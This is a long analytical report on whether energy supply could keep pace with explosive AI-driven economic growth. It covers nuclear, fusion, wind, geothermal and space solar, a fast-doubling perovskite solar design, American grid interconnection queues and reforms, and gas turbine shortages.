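Nuclear plants run around 90% of the time in any weather, need no batteries and soon generate more energy than it took to build them. Beck concludes that reliable low-carbon electricity requires steady sources like these. The US National Academies list large order books and factory production as ways to cut costs, but note that such order books are lacking, partly because nobody wants to be the first buyer. In an economy growing by 30% a year, buyers could overcome this problem by ordering hundreds of identical reactors at once.

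Small reactors are meant to be built in factories, but there is little evidence yet that they are cheaper. Araiinejad and Nair count only two in operation worldwide. They also cite an estimate that electricity from a 300-megawatt model would cost about 45% more than electricity from a large reactor of established design. In March 2026, American regulators gave TerraPower the first construction permit for a commercial-scale advanced reactor. The reactor will start operating in 2030 at the earliest.

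High returns elsewhere in a booming economy would also make nuclear power less attractive to investors, because a reactor ties up money for longer than any other type of power plant. Lazard calculates that raising the after-tax cost of capital from 4.2% to 10% increases the average cost of nuclear electricity from $130 to $291 per megawatt-hour, solar from $53 to $83 and gas from $74 to $105. If automated factories paid for themselves within a year or two, investors would want returns far above 10%.

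Fuel would also limit nuclear power's growth. Known uranium deposits would last about a century at the present rate of use, but only about a decade if reactors supplied all of today's electricity. Further growth would require extracting uranium from seawater or building breeder reactors, which get dozens of times as much energy from each tonne of uranium. Nuclear power could contribute a great deal to a long boom only if robots cut construction time by more than half and the industry changed its fuel supply.

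### Fusion

Fusion would remove the fuel limit, but no fusion power plant exists yet. Microsoft has agreed to buy 50 megawatts from the start-up Helion by 2028, a target that Araiinejad and Nair call aggressive. Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans to open its first plant in Virginia in the early 2030s and has agreed to sell Google 200 megawatts. *Scaling from research to reality* describes the company's goal of thousands of plants by 2050. Even 5,000 plants of 500 megawatts each would supply less electricity than the world uses today.

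Araiinejad and Nair argue that mature fusion plants could compete with solar and wind once the cost of backup is included. They estimate $140 per megawatt-hour for plants that hold the fuel in place with magnets. Estimates for designs that combine magnets with rapid compression run from $51 to $86, but they come from a 2017 study of unbuilt plants.

*Too cheap to meter?* (2026) found that cost projections like these imply learning rates far above those of fission plants. It calls those rates infeasible and considers fusion plants unlikely to operate in the next few decades. That forecast may prove too pessimistic, since AI could speed up the research. But laser fusion is still very far from producing net electricity. The highest-yield shot at America's National Ignition Facility, in April 2025, released 8.6 megajoules. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research centre, calculates that a power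 plant could have turned this into about an eightieth of the electricity that the shot consumed.

Fusion is a poor candidate for the first doublings of energy supply, though it may contribute later. Even if AI solved the physics quickly, construction could still take years, because the first plants would have to be built and tested before factories could start making copies.

### Wind and geothermal power

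Wind farms take only about 18 months to build, and they often produce most in winter, when solar panels produce least. But their costs fall more slowly than solar's, and Binder considers wind too limited to power a much larger economy. Wind could still help with early growth in windy regions, where it would reduce the need for storage.

Geothermal plants use heat from underground and run day and night. They do well in the capital comparison, even though they take three years to build. Traditional plants need hot rock and water close to the surface, so they suit only a few places. New drilling methods could make more sites usable. Lazard estimates that electricity from plants using these methods would cost about $107 per megawatt-hour, near the top of its range for traditional plants. Robots that drilled cheaply might lower that cost a lot, since the heat itself is free.

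### Solar power from the start

Advocates of relying on solar throughout the expansion can point out that it is quick to build, that its costs fall quickly as production grows, and that there is enough sunlight for output to double many times. A solar farm can also start generating as soon as its first rows are connected, whereas a reactor must be finished first. Lighter panels would strengthen the case.

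Making the panels would still take a lot of energy at the start. Explosive growth would need 6 terawatts of new primary energy in its first year. About 2 terawatts of solar electricity could do the same work, because solar avoids the waste heat from burning fuel. At a 20% capacity factor, that would require 10 terawatts of new panels, nearly 20 times what the world installed in 2025. Beck cites central estimates of 3.5 to 4.0 megawatt-hours of primary energy per kilowatt of panels, so making them would take about 135 exajoules, or more than a fifth of today's yearly supply. Even if the boom built only solar farms, most of that energy would have to come from existing coal, oil and gas.

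Beck raises a more serious objection about storage. He compares the electricity a system delivers over its lifetime with the energy needed to build, run and repair it. A Central European fleet of wind and solar delivers 10.7 to 16 times the energy it requires. If hydrogen stores energy for the winter, the ratio falls to between 3.4 and 7.7. Over a 30-year lifetime, that means a payback time of four to nine years, which is too long to sustain 30% annual growth.

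This result is probably too pessimistic for an automated economy. The lifetime total includes replacement parts, which a young fleet would not need for years. The ratio also compares primary energy going in with electricity coming out, which makes it look worse than it would in an economy that ran on electricity. Most importantly, Beck's example is a region with dark winters. Robots don't need to be near cities, so owners could put new factories in sunny deserts, such as those in Arizona or the Sahara, where storage for one night is usually enough and the objection is much weaker than in Germany.

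### Solar power in space

Solar panels in a suitable orbit get almost continuous sunlight and produce three to five times as much energy as they would at a good site on Earth. Whether this is worthwhile depends mainly on launch costs. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) puts the current price at about $1,500 per kilogram. At $250 per kilogram, power in orbit would cost about the same as continuous off-grid solar power on Earth. At $50 per kilogram, orbital power would cost $25 to $45 per megawatt-hour, less than any source on Earth today.

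Reaching those prices depends on SpaceX's Starship rocket. By early 2026 it had flown 11 times, and SpaceX had reused a booster but not the upper stage. Forethought estimates a launch cost of $228 per kilogram if only the booster is reusable, $93 if both stages fly ten times, and $51 if they fly 25 times. Google researchers more cautiously suggest that prices could fall below about $200 per kilogram in the mid-2030s, according to Harper's *The $200/kg Threshold*. Boston Consulting Group (2026) calculates that data centres in orbit would now cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as those on Earth, and considers them unlikely to become competitive.

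Launching the panels need not take much energy compared with what they produce. Each Starship burns about 4,500 tonnes of propellant to lift 150 tonnes of cargo. If a fifth of the propellant is methane, the fuel supplies about 300 megajoules per kilogram of cargo. An array that generated 100 watts per kilogram would produce that much energy in five weeks. Making the rocket, the panels and the liquid oxygen would take additional energy.

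These estimates cover power that satellites use in orbit, which suits computing but not steelmaking. A factory on Earth would need the energy beamed down to a receiving station, and some of it would be lost on the way.

The number of launches would be a bigger obstacle. In Forethought's slower scenario, about 1,095 launches put 4 gigawatts of data centres into orbit in 2031. With the same capacity per launch, one terawatt would take about 270,000 launches, or about 750 a day for a year.

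## Could solar power double in weeks?

A solar power system built for fast growth could double in about 16 days, according to a design that Damon Binder published in 2026. This upper bound assumes that robots do all the work, engineers have had decades to improve the technology, and no other industry limits solar power's growth. At today's production costs, Binder expects a solar-powered economy to take closer to two years to double.

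Solar power could grow far more slowly than this upper bound and still be fast enough for explosive growth. Even if building the system and its factories took ten times as much energy as Binder estimates, solar power could still double in about three months.

### A panel as light as paper

Most of the material in today's panels helps them survive outdoors for decades. Panels would not need to last that long in a power system that doubled every few weeks. Binder's panel is a plastic film that lasts one year. It is less than a tenth of a millimetre thick and weighs about 100 grams per square metre, a little more than office paper. Robots would unroll it across the ground and fasten it with steel staples.

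The film uses perovskites, a family of crystals that absorb light very strongly, instead of silicon. It is a tandem cell, meaning it has two light-absorbing layers. The upper layer captures visible light, and the lower one captures the near-infrared light that passes through. Each is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Thin coatings of aluminium oxide keep out moisture, and a hard layer of silica protects against scratches.

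Making a square metre of this film takes 4.08 megajoules. Almost half of that goes into the plastic and nearly a third into the moisture barriers, while the perovskites account for only 7%. At a sunny site, average sunlight over day and night is about 200 watts per square metre. The panel converts 25% of it to electricity and loses a fifth of that to dust, heat and other causes, which leaves 40 watts. The panel's energy payback time is therefore

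4,080,000 joules / 40 watts = 102,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

### Adding cables, batteries and a power line

Copper cables gather the current from each hectare of panels, and a converter raises its voltage. This equipment adds 1.9 megajoules per square metre to the energy needed to build the system, which brings the energy payback time to 1.7 days. The cables and converters would be enough for a factory that stood beside the panels and ran only in daylight.

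To supply power at night, Binder chose iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into metallic iron as they charge and rust it as they discharge. The ore takes almost no energy to obtain, whereas most storage materials take far more energy to make than they can hold. Even so, each megajoule of storage capacity takes 3.8 megajoules of energy to build, and the battery returns only 55% of the electricity put into it. Lithium-ion batteries return 85% to 90% but need about ten times as much material. The design stores roughly 12 hours of supply and needs about a third more panels to make up for the battery losses.

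The power line consists of bare aluminium wires on steel towers and operates at 500,000 volts above and below ground potential. For the same power loss, doubling the voltage cuts the metal needed in the wires by three-quarters but requires taller towers. The table shows the energy needed for each watt that the system delivers 1,000 kilometres away.

| Part of the system | Embodied energy, megajoules per watt | Payback time, days |
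|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.154 | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and power line | 0.572 | 6.6 |
| Batteries | 0.174 | 2.0 |
| **Total** | **0.90** | **10.4** |

The power line alone takes more energy to build than the panels and batteries together.

### Counting the factories

The 10.4 days cover the energy used to make and install the system's parts, but not to build the smelters and factories that make them. In an economy growing at a continuous rate g, the average machine is only 1/g old, so each product accounts for a much larger share of the energy used to build the machine than it does today.

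Aluminium smelting shows how the calculation works. A smelting pot takes 2.6 terajoules (million megajoules) to build, and the aluminium it makes in a year embodies 62 terajoules. After about 16 days, as much energy has passed through the pot as went into building it. Smelting accounts for 2.97 of the 10.4 days, and multiplying the two figures before rounding gives 46. Adding up the same product for all 36 processes in the design gives 154, in units of days squared. The fastest growth rate then solves

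10.4g + 154g² = 1

where g is the rate per day. The term 10.4g is the share of the system's electricity that goes into new panels, cables and batteries, and 154g² is the share that goes into new factories. They add up to 1 because the system spends all its electricity on its own expansion.

The solution is g = 0.054 per day, so the system doubles in 13 days (0.693/0.054). It uses 56% of its electricity to build new power equipment and 44% to build factories. If factories took no energy to build, the system would double in about a week.

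Construction lags raise the doubling time from 13 to 16 days. Energy spent early counts for more because the system could have used it to grow in the meantime. If the system doubles every 16 days, a megajoule spent 16 days before the first power arrives counts as two. Most of the energy is spent only a day or two before a new panel field starts working. Part of that delay occurs because a field that robots finish at sunset produces nothing until morning. Binder assumes that most factories take two to three weeks to build, and the hottest furnaces up to five.

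### The effect of distance and delay

The next table shows the payback time for different transmission distances, leaving out factories and lags.

| Distance, kilometres | Payback without storage, days | Payback with storage, days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| 500 | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.4 |
| 3,000 | 43.1 | 28.4 |

Batteries save energy on long routes because they let the line carry a steady flow. Without them, the line must carry the midday peak and needs about 2.5 times as much metal to deliver the same average power. Once factories and lags are included, a system with storage doubles in 10 days if the power is used on site and in 16 days if it is sent 1,000 kilometres. Without storage, the doubling times are 9 and 23 days.

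Materials also have to travel between mines, smelters and factories. Most of the energy goes into materials that make two or three such journeys. Even if each journey took 12 days, all of Binder's designs would still double in about a month or less.

Even if all the energy had to be spent a full year before the new equipment produced anything, the same equation would give a doubling time of about 100 days. That delay would rule out doubling in weeks, but growth would still be well above the explosive threshold.

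### Which materials would run short?

Caesium and iodine, both ingredients of the perovskite layers, would run short first. The table compares the materials needed for the 1,000-kilometre design with known reserves, meaning deposits worth mining today.

| Material | Needed for 100 terawatts, million tonnes | Reserves, million tonnes | Power supply that would use up reserves, terawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
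| Caesium | 0.31 | At most 0.19 | 60 |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 6.3 | 70 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 6.0 | 480 |
| Nickel | 26 | 140 | 540 |
| Copper | 88 | 980 | 1,100 |
| Iron | 2,750 | 87,000 | 3,200 |

Sixty terawatts is about three times the world's present primary energy supply of 19 terawatts. A solar system that had reached 19 terawatts and doubled every 16 days would reach 60 within a month. Producers could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost. Caesium would be harder to obtain, though Binder thinks perovskites without it should be possible.

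These amounts cover building the system once. The panels last only a year, so even a system that had stopped growing would run short of materials unless robots recycled the old panels. At 18 terawatts, replacing the panels without recycling would use up the reserves of both iodine and caesium in about four years.

### How present panels compare

Current solar panels have energy payback times of around a year. Stucki, Götz and colleagues (2024), in *Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV systems*, estimated 1.0 year for silicon panels on European roofs and 0.8 years for cadmium telluride, the main thin-film alternative. Estimates for one type of rooftop system vary widely by location, from 0.44 years in India to 1.42 in Canada, according to pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021).

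Such estimates usually count the fuel that solar electricity replaces, whereas Binder counts only the electricity itself. By Binder's method, Beck's figures imply that solar equipment at a sunny site takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it. Binder's panels, cables and converters take 1.7 days, about 200 times faster.

Solar manufacturing has improved much more slowly than that. Stucki and colleagues report that greenhouse gas emissions from rooftop solar power in Switzerland fell from 121 grams per kilowatt-hour in 1996 to 36 in 2023. *Life Cycle Inventories and Analysis of PV Systems* (Stucki 2026) gives 19.7 grams for Central Europe, on slightly different assumptions. The drop from 121 to 19.7 grams is a sixfold improvement in 30 years, though emissions are only a rough guide to energy use because factories can also switch to cleaner power.

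The latest gains came from thinner silicon wafers, finer saw wires and more recycling of scrap, according to pv magazine's *IEA PVPS updates benchmark PV life cycle inventory with 83 factory assessments* (2026). The data may make the industry look better than it is, because Götz, Deuber and colleagues (2026) took the silicon figures in *Life Cycle Inventories of Photovoltaic Systems* from French tenders that favour low-carbon panels. They warn that this may bias the results.

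Binder's design saves so much energy mainly by avoiding silicon wafers and glass. The electricity and heat figures in Stucki and colleagues' study imply that a square metre of silicon panel takes about 220 megajoules to make, not counting the glass and frame. About three-quarters of that goes into producing pure silicon and growing crystals from it. The glass is 3.2 millimetres thick, so it weighs about 8 kilograms per square metre, 80 times as much as Binder's entire panel.

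Published estimates for perovskites support part of this saving. *Circularity in Perovskite-Based Tandem Photovoltaics for Terawatt-Scale Deployment* (2026) reports that tandem panels without silicon take about a sixth as much energy to make as silicon-based ones. A sixth of 220 megajoules is about 37, nine times Binder's 4.08. If his panel took 37 megajoules per square metre, the payback time of the whole system would rise from 10.4 to about 25 days. Ignoring lags, the system would then double in about 24 days, assuming that the extra panel factories took as much energy to build, relative to their output, as the average factory in the design.

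The same paper notes that most assessments leave out inverters, wiring and transport. That is a serious omission for a system like Binder's, where cables, converters and the power line take several times as much energy as the panels.

### Would the film and batteries survive a year?

Binder assumes an efficiency of 25% for a finished perovskite panel, which is optimistic but not extreme, and efficiency is not the main doubt about perovskites. Philipps and Warmuth list a laboratory record of 26.9% for single perovskite cells, compared with 27.9% for silicon. Tandem cells made only of perovskites have reached 28%.

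Durability and mass production are less certain. Moisture damages perovskites, and the design relies on only thin coatings and plastic to keep it out for a year. Mass production depends on whether factories can apply those coatings with faster methods than the one now used for flexible electronics.

Little factory evidence exists to settle these questions. PV Tech's *Lifecycle study of perovskites finds lower environmental impact than silicon modules* describes an assessment based on data from Oxford PV's production line in Germany. Its researchers call the assessment the first to use primary data from industry. But those panels have a perovskite layer on top of a silicon cell, so they still need the wafers that Binder's design avoids. The perovskite data in Götz and colleagues' 2026 inventory also cover panels with silicon, and they come from earlier editions and have not been substantially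 updated.

A shorter film life would slow growth severely only if the film failed within days. If it lasted a month, a system doubling every 16 days would need about a third more film, which would add less than a day to the payback time.

Wind and dust pose a similar risk. Binder allows 11 grams of steel staples per square metre to hold the film down, but a storm could still tear it or bury it in sand. Film lying flat on the ground would also collect more dust than tilted glass. Beck's payback figures for ordinary panels assume the best tilt and no significant dirt, so they are little help in estimating these losses. If dust and damage halved the output, the system would need twice as many panels, cables and converters, which would add about 2.6 days to the 10.4-day payback time.

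The batteries depend on a catalyst made of iron, nitrogen and carbon, which helps oxygen react with the iron. Researchers have shown that it works for hundreds of hours, but it must last a year, or 8,760 hours, in this design. Simpler catalysts could replace it and would only lower the battery's efficiency from 55% to about 50%.

### Replacement, waste and land

Even with panels that last only one year, a system like this could support explosive growth and still leave most of its electricity for other uses. Once growth slowed to 30% a year, about three-quarters of all new panels would replace old ones. But the system takes so little energy to build that growth and replacement together would use only 3% to 4% of its electricity. If the film lasted only a month, that share would be about 9%.

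A system delivering 18 terawatts would discard nearly 70 million tonnes of film a year. For comparison, *A Comparative Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Solar PV Modules* (2026) cites an estimate that the world will discard a total of 60 to 78 million tonnes of solar panels by 2050. The discarded film would contain about a million tonnes of lead, so robots would have to collect even the torn pieces to keep the lead out of soil and water.

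The panels would cover about 680,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Texas. Finding that much sunny land is possible, but covering it within months would require governments to approve projects far faster than they do now.

### Can the factory estimates be trusted?

The AI model Claude helped design the solar power system and estimated the lightest factory that could carry out each of the 36 processes. Nobody has built factories like these. Most are between one and six times lighter than today's equivalents, after adjusting for output. The trucks that deliver parts to the site are 19 times lighter, mainly because Binder assumes they run around the clock.

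Binder checked these estimates by combining the design's list of materials with data on the equipment that American industries used in 2017. Before accounting for lags, the doubling time rose from 13 to 32 days. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on unusually light factories. The check does not test the film or the batteries, because it used the same list of materials.

Claude also estimated the construction times, which are very short by today's standards. Tesla's Shanghai car plant, which was built quickly, took 168 working days, or about eight months. If every factory in the design took that long, solar power would double in about 38 days instead of 16. With 2017 equipment as well, doubling would take roughly two months.

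### Robots and chips might run short first

Binder's equation covers only the solar system and the factories that build it. A real economy would also use electricity for robots, computers and everything else people want, which could only slow the system's growth, so the result is an upper bound for this design. Other designs might grow faster. If factories could make materials using only the thermodynamic minimum of energy, the payback time would fall from 10.4 to 3.4 days. Binder also can't rule out energy supply doubling within several days if very small machines could generate power exactly where they used it.

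Robots, vehicles and chips have much longer supply chains than plastic film and aluminium wire, and Binder thinks it plausible that they would limit growth more than energy would. With today's methods, the whole economy would take at least about five and a half months to double, even if energy were free.

Advanced chips are the clearest example. Chipmakers print the finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines from the Dutch company ASML. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* puts output at about 65 machines a year, with a wait of 12 to 18 months for each. Solar power that doubled every 16 days would grow several million-fold during a one-year wait. Robots could help ASML and its suppliers expand, and many robots might manage with simpler chips, but neither would be likely to cut a year-long production process to a few weeks immediately.

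## Why do permits and grid connections take years?

Permits and grid connections take years because a large project needs studies of its effect on the grid, new equipment to carry its power, and approval from several public bodies. Builders can finish a solar farm in about a year, but American power plants now typically start operating more than five years after their developers apply for a connection, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures reported by the American Public Power Association. Binder's estimates of how fast robots could double the energy supply do not include this wait.

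### From application to operation

Suppose a developer wants to build a 200-megawatt solar farm in the United States. Federal rules require the developer to control at least 90% of the site before applying to the grid operator. The project then joins the interconnection queue, the list of power plants or large users waiting for permission to connect.

The grid operator first does a system impact study, which simulates the grid with the new plant running to check for overloaded lines and unstable voltages. A facilities study then identifies the equipment that would fix these problems and estimates its cost. The last step is an interconnection agreement, a contract that sets the plant's operating terms and its share of the costs.

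*Queued Up*, the Berkeley laboratory's yearly survey (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), found that projects of 20 megawatts or more took a median of about 30 months to get from application to agreement. Projects under 5 megawatts took 12 months. The median for all sizes was well over three years in 2025.

Developers can seek most permits at the same time. A solar farm on private land usually needs zoning approval from the county. One on federal land also needs an environmental review. Congress set a one-year limit on these reviews in 2023, or two years for the most detailed kind. A large gas plant also needs an air permit, and regulators have a year to decide once the application is complete.

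Power plants often take years to open after their developers sign a grid connection agreement. The median time was 35 months for plants that opened in 2024, compared with 11 months for those that opened in 2007. Californian solar farms built since 2018 typically took over four years. Rand and colleagues attribute these delays largely to problems outside the connection process, such as finding buyers for the electricity, getting permits and waiting for transmission lines.

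| Stage | Who decides | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Grid studies and agreement | Grid operator | Over 3 years in 2025 |
| Zoning and local permits | County or town | Varies widely, often during the grid studies |
| Federal environmental review, if needed | Federal agency | Legal limit of 1 or 2 years |
| Agreement to operation | Developer, utility and suppliers | 35 months for plants opened in 2024 |
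| Construction alone | Developer | About 1 year for solar |

The developer of a large data centre instead applies to the local utility, which studies whether its lines and substations can carry the extra demand and then builds whatever is missing. The developer also needs zoning approval, and air permits for backup generators. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, has no queue for large users. Utilities report the demand they expect, and 12 did so in September 2026, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026).

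The time data centres wait for power varies a lot by place. In 2024 Dominion Energy, the utility that serves northern Virginia, warned that the largest data centres might wait up to seven years, although developers can often finish the buildings in two or three.

### Why the queues grow

At the end of 2025, the queues to connect to the American grid held 2,061 gigawatts of proposed power plants and storage, about one and a half times the capacity of the country's existing power plants. Most of it will probably never be built. Of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, 13% was operating by the end of 2025 and 75% had withdrawn. Even after signing a connection agreement, more than 40% of projects withdraw.

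Developers submit so many doubtful projects because they can't know what a connection will cost until the grid operator has studied it. Applying used to be cheap, so it made sense to apply at several sites and keep the best one.

Every withdrawal can then change the study results for other projects. Suppose ten solar farms in one group need a $300 million line upgrade, which costs them $30 million each. If four drop out and the others still need the upgrade, the remaining six must pay $50 million each, and some of them may give up too. The remaining projects might also need only a smaller upgrade, or none, and engineers must rerun the study to find out. Of the 2024 withdrawals for which Rand and colleagues had data, more than a third came at the facilities study or later, when withdrawals cause the most disruption.

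One PJM group shrank from 306 projects in its first phase to 216 in the second and 130 in the third, according to PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026). The system impact studies for the three phases took an average of 120, 183 and 152 days. In a group run by the Southwest Power Pool, which covers the central plains, developers withdrew 126 projects totalling 28.5 gigawatts in spring 2026 after seeing their first results, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026).

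Explosive growth would put far more strain on this system. At a completion rate of 13%, developers apply for nearly eight gigawatts for every one they build. If capacity grew by 30% a year and projects took five years, developers would have to apply each year for 29 times the capacity they completed that year (1.3^5 / 0.13).

Texas avoids part of the problem because its grid operator, ERCOT, lets plants connect without first paying for upgrades to the wider network. Projects there reach a connection agreement in about 23 months on average, compared with about 35 for the closest equivalent service elsewhere. The drawback is that ERCOT orders plants to cut output when lines are full, so they may not be able to sell all their power.

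Europe has similar queues. Great Britain's queue passed 700 gigawatts, several times the country's existing capacity, before the grid operator reordered it in 2025 to favour projects that were ready to build and fitted the government's energy plan. European Union law now gives authorities one year to permit onshore renewable projects in designated areas and two years elsewhere.

In China, government planners decide which large projects go ahead, and state-owned companies build the power lines to them, so few projects are speculative in the American sense. But planners sometimes approve plants faster than lines, which wastes some wind and solar power.

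### Why transmission lines take longer than plants

The IEA estimated in 2023 that new grid infrastructure often takes five to 15 years to plan, permit and complete, compared with one to five years for renewable power plants. A power line needs every site along its route, while the developer of a power plant needs only one and can look elsewhere if the neighbours refuse. If a line needs approval from ten authorities and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agree is about 35%.

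The places along a power line's route may also gain nothing from it, since the power goes elsewhere. States then argue about who should pay. American federal regulators can approve an interstate gas pipeline over a state's objections, but most power lines need approval from each state they cross.

SunZia is a line of about 885 kilometres that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona. Developers proposed it in 2006 and broke ground in 2023. Construction was expected to take less than three years. China started work in 2016 on a line nearly four times as long, from Xinjiang to Anhui, and finished it in about three years. Engineering therefore probably accounts for only a small part of the American delay.

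An automated economy could avoid some long transmission lines by putting factories next to its solar farms. Avoiding all such lines would be much harder, because mines and existing cities can't move.

### Have the reforms worked?

The main American reform is Order 2023, a rule from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states. Grid operators used to study projects one at a time in order of application, but they must now study them in groups and prioritize those that are ready. Developers pay larger deposits, and grid operators face penalties for late studies.

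Queues have since shrunk. California's fell from 363 gigawatts in 2023 to 182 in 2026, according to S&P Global (2026), and batteries accounted for more than half of the drop. The national total fell to 1,919 gigawatts by the end of June 2026. Queues can also shrink without new power plants being built. In May 2026, PJM removed 353 projects totalling 43 gigawatts because they had not reapplied under its new process.

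Waiting times are a better measure. Plants that opened in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 for those that opened in 2025. Order 2023 can explain only part of this drop, since most of those plants joined the queue two years before FERC issued it. Projects that gave up are clearer evidence, as they had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, compared with 35 months in 2025. This suggests that studies now expose weak projects sooner. Grid operators in California, Texas, the central plains and the Midwest also signed connection agreements for a record amount of capacity in 2025.

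The *Generator Interconnection Progress Report* (2026), which the consultancies Brattle and Grid Strategies wrote for the clean-energy business association Advanced Energy United, found that most regions had made notable progress on their backlogs. It also found that withdrawals remained high and that delays after the interconnection agreement were persistent and hard to trace.

Some grid operators have added a fast-track review for power projects. Howland (2026), in *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*, reports that PJM will accept up to ten projects a year for two years. Each must be at least 250 megawatts and able to open within three years. Twenty projects of the minimum size would add 5 gigawatts, a small fraction of what an automation boom would need.

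Reform for large users began later. In October 2025 the US energy secretary directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting users above 20 megawatts. On 18 June 2026 FERC instead ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules or change them. It asked them for faster studies, protection for other customers against rising costs, and new services for users who can reduce their demand. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that FERC stopped short of what the administration wanted. According to the law firm Linklaters (2026), FERC's chairman defended the regional approach as quicker than writing a national rule.

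Progress has still been slow. In October FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM plan, which would have cut power to large users who had not arranged matching new generation. FERC found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November PJM proposed studying power plants and large users together in a single one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Within weeks, Miller (2026) argued on behalf of corporate electricity buyers that this would slow connections for everyone (*The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*). The main proposals are still before FERC, so it is too early to measure any effect on how long data centres wait.

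Texas is changing its process too. It used to study each large user individually, but in June 2026 it approved a first batch study for users of 75 megawatts or more. Developers who miss that batch may have to wait until summer 2027 to apply for the next one.

### Ways around the queue

A data centre can avoid waiting for the grid by generating its own power, but it may still face a dispute over permits. Elon Musk's xAI opened its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 2024, 122 days after starting work. The local grid could supply only a small part of the power it needed, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. Residents and environmental groups objected to the pollution, and the county did not grant an air permit for 15 turbines until July 2025, about a year after the first ones had arrived. On-site gas generation also requires a supply of gas and turbines, which are scarce.

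Data centres can also combine their own generators with a limited grid connection. In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to create services for data centres built beside power plants. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that such a data centre could connect before grid upgrades were finished if it accepted interruptions.

Other users can connect sooner by agreeing to cut demand at peak hours, because utilities build the grid for the few hours a year when demand is highest. In a 2025 test in Phoenix, software from the start-up Emerald AI slowed down jobs that could wait, which cut the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours during peak demand. Researchers at Duke University estimated the same year that the American grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand, about 10% of its peak, if the new users cut their yearly consumption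 by 0.25%. Demand growing by 30% a year would use up that capacity in less than five months.

Switching data centres to their own generators has to be coordinated. On 22 July 2026, data centres using nearly 3.9 gigawatts unexpectedly switched to their own generators after a routine fault on a power line. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) calls this the largest such event in PJM's history and reports that such events have affected voltage and frequency across the eastern grid.

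### Which delays could AI shorten?

AI could help most with the studies, which consist largely of simulations, data checks and cost estimates. Many grid operators are already adopting AI software for them. In the PJM group that shrank to 130 projects, the three rounds of system impact studies took about 15 months in total. Making them instant would remove perhaps a quarter of a five-year wait.

The indirect effect might be larger, because developers who could get a reliable cost estimate for any site within an hour would have little reason to apply for five sites to build at one. Fewer projects would withdraw late, and when one did, grid operators could repeat the study overnight. AI could also draft environmental reports and check permit applications for gaps before officials see them.

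However, AI also makes applications and objections easier to write. A grid operator might receive ten times as many requests, and a county might face a detailed legal challenge to every solar farm. Officials would need to use AI themselves to keep up.

Other delays exist to give people time to respond, so faster paperwork doesn't shorten them. The law sets minimum periods for public notice, hearings and appeals. A landowner can refuse to sell however good the application is, and a town council may not want a data centre. Only legislators, courts or voters can remove these delays.

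### Would competition sweep the rules aside?

Binder and Shulman expect competition between countries to overcome much of this resistance. Governments have moved quickly when they felt threatened. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Germany passed a law that let authorities skip environmental impact assessments for gas import terminals, and its first floating terminal opened within ten months of the invasion. Developers could also pay every neighbour generously for their consent. This would add little to the cost of a solar farm if energy prices rose eightfold, as they would within two years in the earlier example of scarce energy.

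The opposing view is that the people burdened by new projects often don't benefit from them, and can fight them with votes and lawsuits. Data Center Watch, a group that tracks local opposition, had counted $64 billion of blocked or delayed American data-centre projects by early 2025. The US government cites its race with China as a reason for haste, yet the June 2026 orders still left much of the authority with the states. Voters who had just lost their jobs to machines might be even less willing to live next to energy projects that supply those machines. Germany also provides evidence for this view, since it closed its last three nuclear reactors in April 2023, only months after the gas crisis.

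A crisis seems able to override rules most people regard as red tape, but not necessarily objections that voters hold strongly. But explosive growth doesn't require every government to allow rapid building. Suppose places with a fifth of the world's output allowed it and grew by 50% a year, while the rest grew by 3%. World growth would be about 12% in the first year, but it would pass 30% after four and a half years because the fast-growing places would by then produce more than half of the total. Resistance elsewhere would delay explosive growth by a few years but not prevent it, provided the willing places could make or import the equipment they needed.

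## Why are turbines and transformers scarce?

Turbines and transformers are scarce because orders have grown much faster than production capacity, and manufacturers are wary of expanding because earlier booms ended badly. A buyer may now wait six years for a large gas turbine and up to four for a large transformer. Robots could do much of the work that delays production, but someone would still have to decide to build the factories.

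### How long are the waits?

A gas turbine burns fuel to spin a shaft that drives a generator, and three companies make most of the large ones. Jaffe (2026) reported in August that GE Vernova had 116 gigawatts under contract, Siemens Energy 69 and Mitsubishi 35. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie puts the world's manufacturing capacity at 60 to 70 gigawatts a year, according to EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026). At that rate, the combined 220 gigawatts would take the whole industry more than three years to build.

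GE Vernova has the longest queue for gas turbines. It reported 62 gigawatts under contract in October 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025) and 122 a year later (GE Vernova, 2026). *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the company shipped 5 gigawatts, signed contracts for another 11 and sold production slots for 2032. The company expects its 2026 orders to cost about 50% more per kilowatt than its 2025 orders. *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026) reports waits of three years or more at Siemens Energy.

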